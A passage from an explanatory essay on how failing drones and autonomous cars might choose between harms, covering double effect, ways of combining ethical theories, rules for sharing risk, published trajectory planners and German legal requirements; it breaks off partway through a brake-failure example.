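Defenders of double effect can justify human self-sacrifice by treating the death as a side effect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a soldier throws himself on a grenade to protect others, intending to block the blast and merely foreseeing his own death. A modeller could treat the drone's destruction the same way, because it protects the civilians by blocking the missile and they would be just as safe if it survived. But this reasoning also removes the second rule's objection to pushing the man from the bridge, since the five people on the track would be just as safe if he survived stopping the trolley.

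Some harms are so close to the means that it is hard to say whether a person intends them or only foresees them. Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*, and according to the encyclopedia, no clear solution has emerged. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) studies cases in which someone intends one thing, knows that it is equivalent to another, and still does not intend the other. A program with a suitable logic could therefore distinguish intending to stop the missile from intending to lose the drone, but someone would still have to decide which harms to treat as separate from the means.

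A better answer is that the second rule is not meant to forbid harms like the loss of a drone. The doctrine's traditional prohibition concerns grave harms such as killing an innocent person. The paper's rule is far too broad because it covers every negative fact, meaning anything undesirable for the agent. In the 2016 example, Sam can also buy the sweet, which leaves him with no money. Taken literally, the rule would forbid this, because spending the money is how he gets the sweet.

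If the second rule covers only harm to people, blocking the missile becomes acceptable. The drone's loss can still count under the third rule, but the civilians' safety outweighs it. With OneForEach, double effect then requires the drone to block the missile, as the utilitarian function does. With EachForOne, it permits both options.

Govindarajulu and colleagues make a narrower change, in a line of work that includes *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017). Their version lets an agent use a harm as a means if it knows that the bad effects are confined to itself. This may not permit the military drone to block the missile, because doing so also leaves the factory under threat. The drone can qualify only if the condition applies just to the harm used as the means. The knowledge requirement is also hard to meet, since a drone that can't see the ground doesn't know that its wreckage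 will miss everyone.

Neither change makes every sacrifice of a machine acceptable. If a drone is carrying blood to a hospital, its loss may kill a patient, and the modeller should record that as a separate harm. A car with passengers can't sacrifice only itself. The philosopher Shelly Kagan remarks that if someone else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would say that this person intended the harm to him as a means of saving the others. A car that drove into the path of a runaway lorry to shield a bus queue would be doing much the same to its passengers, who have not volunteered.

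### The stadium drone

For the stadium drone, which does have a fault, the functions need some assumptions beyond those in the earlier encodings:

- The crowd's safety is preferable to the passengers', because the fall would injure ten people and the collision two. Both matter more than the altitude rule.
- Injuring the passengers and breaking the altitude rule are each proportionate to sparing the crowd. Injuring the crowd is not proportionate to sparing the passengers or keeping the rule.
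- Climbing and doing nothing are both neutral in nature.
- Only harm to people can count as a harmful means.

Without the last assumption, the second rule could forbid the climb merely because it breaks the 500-foot altitude limit. The drone gets away from the crowd by exceeding that limit, so the breach would count as a harmful means.

| | Climb | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | acceptable | unacceptable |
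| Duty-based | acceptable | acceptable |
| Double effect, if the climb itself saves the crowd | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Double effect, if only the collision saves the crowd | unacceptable | unacceptable |

Both criteria for comparing sets give these verdicts. If the climb takes the drone clear of the stadium, climbing is permissible under all three theories, and doing nothing is permissible only under the duty-based function. If only the collision keeps the drone from hitting the crowd, the climb is impermissible under double effect, provided that the modeller treats the collision and the passengers' injuries as one harm. Doing nothing breaks the third rule in both versions.

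Changing one label can change which options a theory accepts. If the modeller labels the climb bad because the drone steers into an occupied aircraft, the duty-based function accepts only doing nothing, which is the opposite of the utilitarian verdict. Double effect then rejects both options in both versions, because a bad decision breaks its first rule. If the modeller also labels falling on the crowd bad, the duty-based function rejects both options too.

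The utilitarian verdict depends on the assumption about numbers. If the modeller ranks people above rules but refuses to prefer one group of people to another, the climb meets only one of the two required conditions. Under EachForOne it has the better good but not the lesser evil, and under OneForEach it has the lesser evil but not the better good. Both options are therefore undetermined.

If the program returns "undetermined" or "both unacceptable" and outputs no action, the drone falls on the crowd because its battery is flat. The designer therefore has to set a default for these cases, and in the stadium case that default may matter more than the theories.

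### When the theories conflict

A drone can show its operator each theory's verdict if it has a working link and enough time. It cannot do this after losing the link, so designers need to decide before take-off how the program will handle conflicting verdicts.

The program can start by checking whether the conflict between theories affects the choice. *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (Jeromela, 2019) uses a method that attaches each argument to a value, such as Kantian or utilitarian ethics. An argument withstands an attack if its value ranks higher than the attacking argument's. Some conclusions hold under every ranking, others only under some. Similarly, if the climb itself saves the crowd and both options are neutral in nature, climbing is acceptable under all three theories, so the designers don't have to agree on a theory. They do have to agree on one if only the collision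 saves the crowd.

#### Voting and weighting

Bonnemains and colleagues propose to explore voting, among other methods. If each theory casts one vote for every option it accepts, the military drone blocks the missile by two votes to one under OneForEach. Under EachForOne the vote is tied at two each, so the outcome depends on a technical choice about how to compare sets. The votes are also not independent, because the first rule of double effect repeats the duty-based test, so an option labelled bad loses two votes.

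Designers can also give theories different weights. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, start with each theory's *credence*, the share of people who support it, and adjust it to the circumstances. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of scarce insulin that many diabetics may need. A duty to help people in immediate danger favours saving the patient. A utilitarian calculation favours saving the insulin, but only if the blockade continues, and the robot has little time or computing power to predict whether it will. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the weight of the utilitarian score for saving the insulin by a small number, such as 0.1.

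They prove that this kind of adjustment can violate the *weak Pareto principle*, which requires the combined ranking to place one option above another if every theory does. For example, a drone might have two possible crash sites and start by giving two theories equal weight. It can't predict the consequences at site A well, so it cuts the utilitarian weight there to a tenth of its original value. The drone then rescales the weights for each site so they add up to one.

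| | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, poor forecast | −10 | −2 | −2.7 |
| Site B, good forecast | −9 | −1 | −5 |

Both theories prefer site B, but the drone chooses site A. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that it is not necessarily a flaw. It probably is a flaw when a technical fault forces the dilemma, because every option is then harmful and the scores are likely to be negative. Giving less weight to a large negative score makes an option look better, so the drone would favor the site it had the least information about.

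The paper's advice on context also conflicts with itself after a fault. It favours rules when time is short, because a program can apply them quickly, but gives them less weight when a situation is new, because the people who wrote them may not have foreseen it. A drone whose battery fails above a full stadium has little time and is in a new situation.

#### Counting objections

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that lets designers rank ethical theories or leave them tied. The program evaluates each plan in hindsight from each of its possible outcomes. It records an objection to an outcome under a theory if, by that theory's standards, another plan could have led to a better outcome and also had a better expected outcome beforehand, so bad luck alone doesn't produce an objection. An objection under a lower-ranked theory can be blocked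 if the plan objected to is better than the alternative under a higher-ranked theory. The program weights the remaining objections by the probability of the outcomes they apply to and picks the plan with the lowest total.

Suppose the stadium drone ranks utilitarianism and a ban on flying into people equally. If climbing into the aircraft is certain to hurt its passengers, each option faces one certain objection, and the options tie. If the passengers have an even chance of escaping unhurt, the objection to climbing applies in only half the cases, so the drone climbs. The method therefore breaks some ties that a simple vote would leave.

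However, the paper's formula counts a separate objection to a plan for each better outcome of a rival plan. A modeller could therefore make a plan look worse by dividing the rival's outcomes into more grades of injury, without changing what happens to anyone.

Kolker and colleagues tested their program on the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. When they gave equal rank to Hal's interests, Carla's interests and an absolute ban on stealing, the program selected stealing. When they included only the two people's interests and ranked Carla's first, it selected not stealing. Each run took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, which would be fast enough for a failing drone. But the researchers had supplied all the actions and probabilities, many of which a real drone would have to work out.

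#### Fixing a theory in advance

The remaining approach is to choose one theory before the machine is deployed, which makes its behaviour easier to predict. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) trains a component for self-driving cars under either a utilitarian framework, which minimises casualties, or a Kantian one, which prohibits using people as mere instruments whatever the outcome. It evaluates the component on 200 human-annotated collision scenarios. A manufacturer would still have to decide which framework to install.

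*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) argues against building in an ethical theory because none is widely accepted. It instead proposes agents that act on moral reasons, following a formal account by the philosopher John Horty. The objection is fair, but an operator can still choose a theory for a narrow purpose, such as setting a policy for falling drones, without claiming that it settles ethics in general.

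Many designers would probably prefer to combine theories. *Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering* (2026), which concerns drones that scare birds away from runways, combines duties, consequences and virtues, and lists resolving conflicts between them as one of the remaining challenges. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, warns that combining theories risks cherry-picking convenient features from each without considering how they fit into the machine's reasoning as a whole.

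A designer could combine the two theories by using double effect as a filter and letting the utilitarian function choose among the options that pass. If the climb itself saves the crowd, only climbing passes, so the drone climbs. If only the collision saves the crowd, neither option passes. The designer could then let the utilitarian function choose between the two rejected options, but the drone would climb, using the passengers in the way the filter was meant to forbid. The designer could instead program the drone to do nothing, and it would fall on the crowd. The filter works well when at least one option passes, but in the hardest dilemmas none does, and the outcome depends on the designer's fallback rule.

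## Choosing when the harms are only probable

A drone that has lost a propeller may aim for an empty lawn and land on the path beside it. Most of the methods described so far cannot represent this properly, because someone has to enter each harm as either certain or possible, without a probability.

The fault that forces a choice often makes the results of that choice harder to predict. An electrical failure that stops a drone's motors may also shut down the camera that would have shown who is below. A drone with one weak motor drifts, so its software can choose only roughly where to land. Other people also become harder to predict. Pedestrians who see a car approaching a crossing expect it to brake, so they may step out even when it can't.

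*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) gives an example in which the car has no technical fault. On a two-lane bridge, an oncoming bus veers into the car's lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate one. It can also try to squeeze past on the right. That works if the bus returns to its own lane, which is unlikely, and otherwise causes a severe crash. A model that gives each action a single, certain outcome would misrepresent squeezing past, whether it listed the result as harmless or severe.

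Partly for this reason, *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler et al., 2021) argues that engineers should build on the ethics of risk, which concerns how much risk it is acceptable to impose on whom.

### Expected harm

The expected harm of an option is the probability of each harm multiplied by its severity, summed over the people affected. Goodall writes it as a sum over everything that might happen if the car takes a given path:

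```
expected harm = sum of  severity(outcome) × probability(outcome, given the path)
```

Suppose, on an invented scale, the head-on crash has a severity of 5 and the crash beside the bus has a severity of 8. If the bus returns to its lane with probability q, squeezing past has an expected harm of 8 × (1 − q). This is lower than the head-on crash's 5 only if q is above 37.5 per cent. Goodall describes the bus's return as a low-probability event, so on these numbers the car should hit the bus head-on.

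According to Goodall, the hardest technical part of the calculation is working out the options and probabilities, and the hardest moral part is assigning the severities, because someone has to rate death, injury and property damage on a single scale.

### Three rules for sharing risk

The total risk does not show who bears it. In an invented example, a failing drone can reach only two landing sites. Landing at site A exposes each of ten people to a 1 per cent risk of death, and landing at site B exposes one person to a 6 per cent risk.

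| | Landing A | Landing B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Highest individual risk | 1% | 6% |
| Average difference in risk between two people | 0.18 points | 1.09 points |

The drone chooses B under the rule of *least total risk*, because 0.06 expected deaths is less than 0.10. This rule applies the utilitarian calculation to probabilities.

The rule of *lowest worst risk* favours A, because nobody there faces more than 1 per cent. The philosopher Derek Leben proposed a similar rule for cars, based on John Rawls's idea that fair principles are those people would choose without knowing their own position. Leben argues that such people would choose the option that gives the worst-placed person the best chance of survival. That is doubtful here, because someone with an equal chance of being any of the eleven people would face a risk of 0.9 per cent under A and 0.55 per cent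 under B, and so would have a selfish reason to choose B. The rule also takes no account of how many people are at risk. It would still favour A if A put a thousand people at 5 per cent each, with 50 expected deaths.

*Equal treatment* is harder to define. One version is to minimise the differences between people's risks. Among the eleven people, the risks differ in ten of the 55 possible pairs, by 1 percentage point under A and 6 under B, so A is also the better choice under this rule. But it can't be the only rule, because a landing that put all eleven people at 6 per cent risk would be perfectly equal and clearly worse than B.

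The philosopher Norbert Paulo and his co-authors point out that "equal" treatment can mean different things, and prefer the term "impartiality". A lottery is another way to treat people equally. If the drone chose A with a probability of six in seven and B otherwise, all eleven people would face the same risk of about 0.86 per cent before the draw. That is lower than the 1 per cent that ten of them face under A, and the expected deaths also fall slightly, to 0.094. But controllers and other pilots would be unable to predict the landing site.

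The least-total rule's choice of B depends heavily on the estimated risk there. The rule should have chosen A if B's true risk is above 10 per cent. If the true risk is double the estimate, for example, B has 0.12 expected deaths. The lowest-worst rule is less sensitive in this case, since its choice would change only if A's true risk were more than six times the estimate. An error that doubles both risks changes neither choice. The dangerous errors are those that affect the sites differently, for example when smoke hides one of them from the camera.

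### The Munich planner

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich built these ideas into software that plans a car's trajectory (its path and its speed along it). *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes the planner, which later work has built on. The final version of the paper was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

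At each time step, the planner does the following:

1. It generates many candidate trajectories from the car's current position and speed.
2. For each trajectory, it estimates the risk to every road user.
3. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity, partly according to whether they stay below a maximum acceptable risk.
4. It takes the trajectory with the lowest cost from the best level available.

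The risk estimate needs a collision probability and a measure of harm. A neural network predicts each road user's position at each moment as a bell-shaped distribution around the most likely position. The planner then calculates the probability of a collision from these predictions and the shapes of the car and the other road user.

The harm model starts with the sudden change in speed that a collision causes. For road user A, hit by road user B:

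```
Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × √( v(A)² + v(B)² − 2·v(A)·v(B)·cos α )
```

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2. The model converts this change into a harm H between 0 and 1:

```
H = 1 / (1 + exp(c0 − c1·Δv − c_area))
```

The researchers fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The scale follows the probability of at least one serious injury. They deliberately left out age, gender and property damage.

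Risk is probability times harm. The planner takes the highest value along the trajectory instead of adding the values up, because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent. A car that stays close to a cyclist for three seconds may therefore get the same score as one that comes equally close for an instant.

The planner combines the risks in a cost function:

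```
J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R
```

- J_B is the average risk to all road users.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, raised to a power that can reduce its influence.
- J_R is a discount for risks to people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

The third term, which the researchers call the maximin principle, ignores probability, unlike the lowest-worst-risk rule. It therefore doesn't favour either landing A or landing B, because the worst possible harm in both is death. If the other terms had little weight, it could also steer a car away from a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash and towards a near-certain broken leg.

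The responsibility discount is flawed as printed because the formula for J_B divides by the number of road users, but the formula for J_R does not. With five road users, each person's risk has a weight of one fifth in J_B, so someone with a responsibility of 0.3 would have a net weight of −0.1. Increasing the risk to that person would then lower the cost unless the other terms prevented it. The researchers say that the planner should never do this. Dividing J_R by the number of road users as well would solve the problem.

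In normal driving, the planner penalises discomfort and slow progress as well as risk. If no trajectory is valid, for instance because every one exceeds the maximum acceptable risk, it minimises risk alone. It would probably do this if the car's brakes failed with a pedestrian ahead. The paper gives no value for the maximum acceptable risk, which the researchers want society to decide.

They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They weighted the principles equally, and they left out the responsibility term because the simulated traffic did not react to the car. They compared this ethical version with a selfish version, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard version, which ignored risk. The ethical and selfish versions both reduced risk for everyone compared with the standard one. The 100 highest risks in each group were much lower with the ethical version than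 with the selfish one for people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, and similar for the car itself.

In the simulated accidents, total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish versions, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of accidents and partly to inaccurate risk estimates. The planner also accounts only for uncertainty about how other road users will move. It treats everyone's current position as known and the car as able to follow its chosen path, and a fault can make either assumption false.

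### Later planners

Other researchers have since used the same measures of risk in reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) presents a program called EthicAR, which earns rewards for progress and smooth driving and separately accumulates a risk score. The score combines the Munich planner's average risk, differences in risk and worst harm. The program is trained to maximise its reward while keeping the expected total risk score below a set limit.

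EthicAR chooses a target speed, a sideways position and how long to take to reach them, up to two seconds. Conventional control software then steers and brakes. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the training replays them more often than others. Without this extra replay, the program did not learn to stay within the limit.

Li and Okhrin trained it on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others. The table gives the average risk scores for the strictest cost limit, 0.6, and for a simpler program with no limit.

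| | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| EthicAR, everyone's risk | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| EthicAR, own risk only | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Simpler program, penalty for everyone's risk | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Simpler program, penalty for own risk | 0.164 | 0.040 |
| Simpler program, no risk term | 0.398 | 0.082 |

Most of the reduction in risk to others comes from considering risk at all. In the simpler program, a penalty for the car's own risk cut the risk to others by more than half, and extending the penalty to everyone hardly reduced it further. The difference between the two versions of EthicAR is larger, but the scores varied by about 0.07 around each average. The versions also applied the same numerical limit to two different costs, so the limit may have been stricter for one cost than for the other.

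The difference is clearer in how the programs drove. On a narrow two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic, EthicAR stayed behind a cyclist, while the program with no risk term tried to overtake with very little room. These results don't show how EthicAR would handle a fault, because Li and Okhrin assume reliable perception and EthicAR learned about braking only from cars whose brakes worked.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that these planners also make the mistake of calculating everyone's risk from the car's point of view. A car overtaking in another driver's blind spot may calculate that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver doesn't know the car is there and might move across. They therefore calculate the risk of each possible collision twice, once using the car's uncertainty about the other road user and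 once using an estimate of that road user's uncertainty about the car.

In 683 simulated scenarios, a planner that gave both calculations equal weight exposed the car to 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk than a selfish planner did, but reduced the risk to each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. A planner that considered only the others' side performed worst overall, because it put its own car at high risk without consistently protecting the others much better.

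This approach would suit a car with a fault, although the researchers didn't test one. When a car's brakes fail, it suddenly becomes much less predictable to people nearby, who assume it can stop. A planner that accounted for their uncertainty would keep further away from them. But it would need a model of what they expect, and such models are still at an early stage. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the level of uncertainty by hand.

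They also report that the prediction network, WaleNet, which the Munich planner uses too, often predicted physically impossible movements and was overconfident about the first moments of its predictions. When a prediction exceeded a limit on acceleration, they replaced it with the assumption that the road user would keep the same speed and rate of turn. An overconfident network can make a collision seem almost impossible when it is merely unlikely, and the planner would then minimise a cost function based on the wrong probabilities.

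### What a brake or steering fault changes

A planner can choose only among trajectories that the car can follow. The *reachable set* contains all the states, such as positions and speeds, that the car can reach within a given time. If every state it can reach leads to a collision, the car is in an *inevitable collision state*. A fault can put a car in this state even if nothing on the road has changed.

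In the earlier brake example, a car travelling at 50 km/h without brakes reaches the pedestrian in 1.8 seconds. If the tyres allow a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the car can move about 6.5 metres to the side in that time, ignoring the delay in turning the wheels. That is far enough to reach the next lane or the pavement, but the car arrives there at full speed.

If the steering locks while the car is going straight, the car can still brake and stop ten metres short of the pedestrian, but on a bend the same fault sends it out of its lane. Engineers often prefer braking in a straight line to swerving, partly because it makes the best use of the tyres' grip. Hölzer (2025) argues in *Enter Technico* that straight-line braking should be the default when a crash is likely. This default works for most steering faults on a straight road but is useless when the fault is in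 the brakes.

The planner therefore needs to account for the fault. If it still assumes normal brakes, it will choose a hard stop as the safest trajectory, and the car will hit the pedestrian because it cannot brake hard enough. The controller in *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) accounts for faults by narrowing the limits for each wheel. A damaged actuator might keep only part of its normal steering angle, steering speed or torque, and the controller recalculates what the car can do within those limits.

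Detecting the fault takes time. If the car brakes for half a second to test whether the brakes work, it travels about 7 metres, and the distance it can then move sideways before reaching the pedestrian drops from 6.5 metres to 3.4. That may still be enough, but testing for a full second would leave only 1.3 metres. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of backup planning, finds that most methods assume ideal fault detection and control. It describes one exception, a method for stopping safely after the power steering fails, which accounts for the limited force left to turn the wheels.

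### Ground risk from drones

The risk that a drone poses to people on the ground depends on how often it fails, how large an area it hits, how many people are there, and how well buildings protect them. A simple model multiplies these factors:

```
expected deaths per flight hour =
    failures per hour × impact area × people per square metre
    × share of people without shelter × chance of death if hit
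```

The impact area is larger than the drone because people have width and height. A drone one metre across that descends at 60 degrees can hit a standing adult anywhere in an area of about 4 square metres. At 10 degrees, the area grows to about 19 square metres because the drone travels much farther horizontally between head height and the ground.

Suppose, in another invented example, that a drone fails and crashes once every 10,000 flight hours, with an impact area of 4 square metres. It flies over a suburb with 2,500 people per square kilometre, a tenth of whom are outdoors, and half of the people it hits would die. The expected number of deaths per crash is 0.0005, or one death per 2,000 crashes. At one crash every 10,000 hours, that is one expected death per 20 million flight hours.

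Once a fault has forced the drone down, the failure rate no longer matters. The drone should compare the risks of its possible crashes. One death in 2,000 crashes is much more worrying than one in 20 million flight hours, and an operator who knows only the hourly figure may conclude that the choice of landing site hardly matters.

Aviation authorities in Europe and elsewhere use a method called SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment) to assess drone flights that need individual approval. An international group of aviation authorities published version 2.5 in 2024. In this version, the operator looks up an initial ground risk class in a table, based on the drone's size and maximum speed and the population density below. For a drone up to one metre across that flies no faster than 25 metres per second, the class is 4 if there are fewer than 500 people per square kilometre and 5 if fewer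 than 5,000. The class rises by one for roughly every tenfold increase in density. The operator can lower it by showing that most people will be under shelter, or that a parachute will soften the impact.

In SORA, the operator combines the final ground risk class with the risk of hitting other aircraft to get a level from I to VI, instead of entering a failure rate. The higher the level, the more evidence the operator must provide that the drone and crew are reliable. The formula can likewise start from a risk target and give the highest failure rate that meets it. SORA's target is no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours, so the suburban drone above could fail once in 500 hours and still meet it.

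These classes help an authority decide whether a flight may take place. They are too coarse for choosing where a failing drone should land, because a single density band can contain both a packed playground and an empty car park.

### Choosing where to land

An emergency landing planner first rules out every site the drone can't reach with its remaining power and control. It then scores the rest, usually from maps of population, buildings and roads, and directs the drone to the one with the lowest expected harm. If the camera still works, the planner can check the site for people on the way. Safe2Ditch, an experimental NASA system, chooses from a stored list of sites and diverts the drone to another if its camera detects people or vehicles at the first site.

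The safest landing site is not always the best choice, because the drone may be less likely to reach it. In an invented example, a drone can try to land in a nearby park or a more distant empty field. If it runs out of power on the way to either, it falls on a street.

| | Park | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting there | 99% | 80% |
| Expected deaths if it gets there | 0.002 | 0.00005 |
| Expected deaths if it falls on the street | 0.02 | 0.02 |
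| Overall expected deaths | 0.0022 | 0.0040 |

The drone should land in the park, although the field is 40 times safer if the drone can reach it. The field is the better choice only if the drone has more than about an 89 per cent chance of getting there. That chance depends on the remaining charge, which the drone may not measure accurately, especially if the fault is in the battery.

Rules for sharing risk other than minimising the total can give absurd answers here. Suppose a drone can come down at a random point in either a concert crowd of 5,000 people on 10,000 square metres, or a garden of 1,000 square metres where one person is working. With an impact area of 4 square metres, each concertgoer would have a 0.04 per cent chance of being hit, and the gardener would have a 0.4 per cent chance. Minimising either the highest individual risk or the differences in risk would send the drone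 into the crowd, where it would hit two people on average. Minimising total risk would send it into the garden, where it would probably hit nobody. Minimising total risk is therefore the most sensible starting point for a falling drone, perhaps with a limit on how much risk any one person may face.

### Unreliable estimates

Critics of risk calculation object that the probabilities are too unreliable to justify decisions about life and death. Census data, for example, record where people live, so a planner that uses them on a weekday afternoon may overestimate the number of people in a suburb and underestimate the number in a shopping street.

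Errors can also be unfair. Lim and Taeihagh (2019) warn in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs* that biased data can lead a car to allocate more risk to some groups than to others. This could happen through detection. If the software multiplies harm by its confidence that a shape is a person, someone it identifies with 60 per cent confidence gets less protection than someone it identifies with 99 per cent confidence. If it detects children less reliably than adults, it will systematically put children at greater risk.

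A planner that chooses the site with the lowest estimated risk tends to choose one whose risk it has underestimated. If a drone compares ten sites with the same true risk, and each estimate is equally likely to be half or double the true value, at least one estimate will almost certainly be too low, and the planner will choose that site. The true risk there is twice the estimate, so a site that appears to meet a maximum acceptable risk may exceed it. The planner can also reject a site with an accurate estimate in favour of a slightly more dangerous one whose risk it has underestimated.

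The usual reply is that methods without probabilities depend on predictions too. To apply a ranked list of duties, someone must decide whether a landing "may" harm people, which is a very crude estimate of probability. This is a good reply to the claim that designers should avoid estimates altogether, but it doesn't make numerical estimates more accurate.

A more useful response is to calculate with ranges. If the risk at landing B is between 3 and 12 per cent, its expected deaths are between 0.03 and 0.12, which isn't enough to tell whether B is better than A. A cautious designer could use the upper end of each range, which would make the drone choose A. This favours sites with better data, whereas the earlier crash-site program favoured sites with worse data because it gave less weight to uncertain harms. But using the upper end can be too cautious. For example, a drone might land among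 ten people it has detected because its sensors can't confirm that a dark field is empty.

### Penalising people who protect themselves

Suppose a car whose brakes have failed must hit one of two cyclists, and the expected injury if hit is 0.2 for the one with a helmet and 0.3 for the other. Hitting the cyclist with the helmet gives the lowest total risk, the lowest worst risk and the smallest difference in risk between the cyclists, so all three rules lead to the same choice. Under each rule, the helmet's protection becomes a reason to hit the person wearing it, so switching to another of these rules doesn't solve the problem.

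Some defenders reply that such cases are too rare to discourage anyone from wearing a helmet, because helmets help in every ordinary fall. That is probably true, but it only answers the worry about incentives, and the helmeted cyclist can still complain that the car has used a sensible precaution against them.

Designers can instead leave protective equipment out of the harm model. The Munich planner's inputs include mass, speed, the angle of impact and the part of the vehicle hit, but not helmets. The two cyclists then have the same estimated harm, so the planner chooses between them on other grounds. As a result, the car will sometimes cause the worse injury. Even without helmet data, the planner estimates less harm for someone in a heavy car than for a pedestrian. Its designers accept this because heavy vehicles bring more danger to the road.

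Shelter raises the same question for drones. A planner that assigns a low risk to people indoors will tend to route drones over houses instead of parks. Few residents would feel penalized for being sheltered, as long as the risk to them remains tiny. This routing would be harder to justify if every delivery drone in town had its emergency route over the same street.

### Values hidden in the weights

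Setting the weights in a cost function is an ethical choice, even when the weights are equal. The Munich planner's terms can be applied to landings A and B by treating each death as a harm of 1. The average risk is then 0.36 percentage points lower at B, the average difference in risk between people is 0.91 points smaller at A, and the worst harm is the same at both. With equal weights, the planner chooses A, which favours equality over lower average risk. It chooses B only if average risk has more than 2.5 times the weight of equality.

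Hölzer points out that software could reduce the total number of crashes while shifting danger from people in cars to pedestrians and cyclists. *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the attempt to combine principles in this way. Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise the objection: some of the principles have lost their original context and may directly oppose each other.

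Supporters can reply that principles conflict in any serious ethical decision, and that a weighted sum at least shows how the designer resolved the conflict. Leaving a principle out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, stress that the machine does no moral reasoning, so people must supply the values in its calculations. Designers could also publish the ratio of weights at which a decision changes, such as the 2.5 above, which would tell the public more than the weights alone.

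This reply works only if someone examines all the numbers, including those outside the ethical part of the program. EthicAR's ordinary driving reward deducts 10 points for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian, hitting a cyclist or leaving the road. On that reward alone, a car without brakes would gain nothing by driving onto an empty verge to avoid a pedestrian. The car may still learn to do so from the separate limit on risk, but Li and Okhrin did not test such a case.

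## Who decides which harm is worse

Designers chose EthicAR's penalties of 10 and 15 points, the ranks in Ethan's policy, and the labels in the tests drawn from ethical theories. None of these methods can determine on its own how bad a harm is. Designers who don't want to choose the values alone can take them from the law, surveys of the public, or examples that people have already judged.

### The German rules

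Germany has written some of these values into law. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a 14-member commission, chaired by a former constitutional judge, to draft ethical guidelines for automated driving. The members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop, a consumer advocate, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), sets out 20 rules, a few of which concern unavoidable harm.

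Under rule 5, engineers should design cars so that dilemmas do not arise. If harm is still unavoidable, rule 7 gives human life top priority, so a car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

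The commission did not go further because, according to Rule 8, a choice between one life and another depends on the specific situation, so nobody can program it in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court reviewing the circumstances afterwards may find the driver not culpable. The commission doubts that anyone can turn such judgements into general instructions for software.

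Parliament adopted part of this in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, which also contains the duty to stop after a lost link, requires an autonomous car to have an accident-avoidance system that does the following:

- It avoids and reduces harm by design.
- If the car must harm one legal interest or another, it takes account of how important each one is, and gives the protection of human life the highest priority.
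- If the car must endanger one human life or another, it does not weight them further by personal characteristics.

A legal interest is anything the law protects, such as life, health or property. Parliament left out the commission's ban on offsetting victims.

The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance, sets out the details. The car must recognise the people, animals and objects around it, predict how they will move, weigh the risks to every legal interest affected, and carry out a suitable manoeuvre. If it can save its occupants' lives only by endangering people outside, it must not rank the protection of those people below that of the occupants. The ministry added this rule after a Mercedes representative said the company's cars would put their occupants first. The rule is still in the version amended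 in May 2026.

### The rules as constraints

An engineer could add these requirements to a risk planner like those in the previous section:

```
inputs:   the harm model reads no age, sex, health or social status
order:    compare risk to life first, then injury, then animals and property
weights:  weight(person outside) ≥ weight(occupant)
```

The second line goes slightly beyond the Act, which puts life first but doesn't state the rest of the order. The rest comes from the commission's rule 7.

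In an invented example, a car's brakes fail and it can go in three directions.

| | Pedestrians' risk of death | Passenger's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on, towards one pedestrian | 40% | none | 0.4 |
| Left, into a parked lorry | none | 10% | 0.1 |
| Right, towards three pedestrians | 40% each | none | 1.2 |

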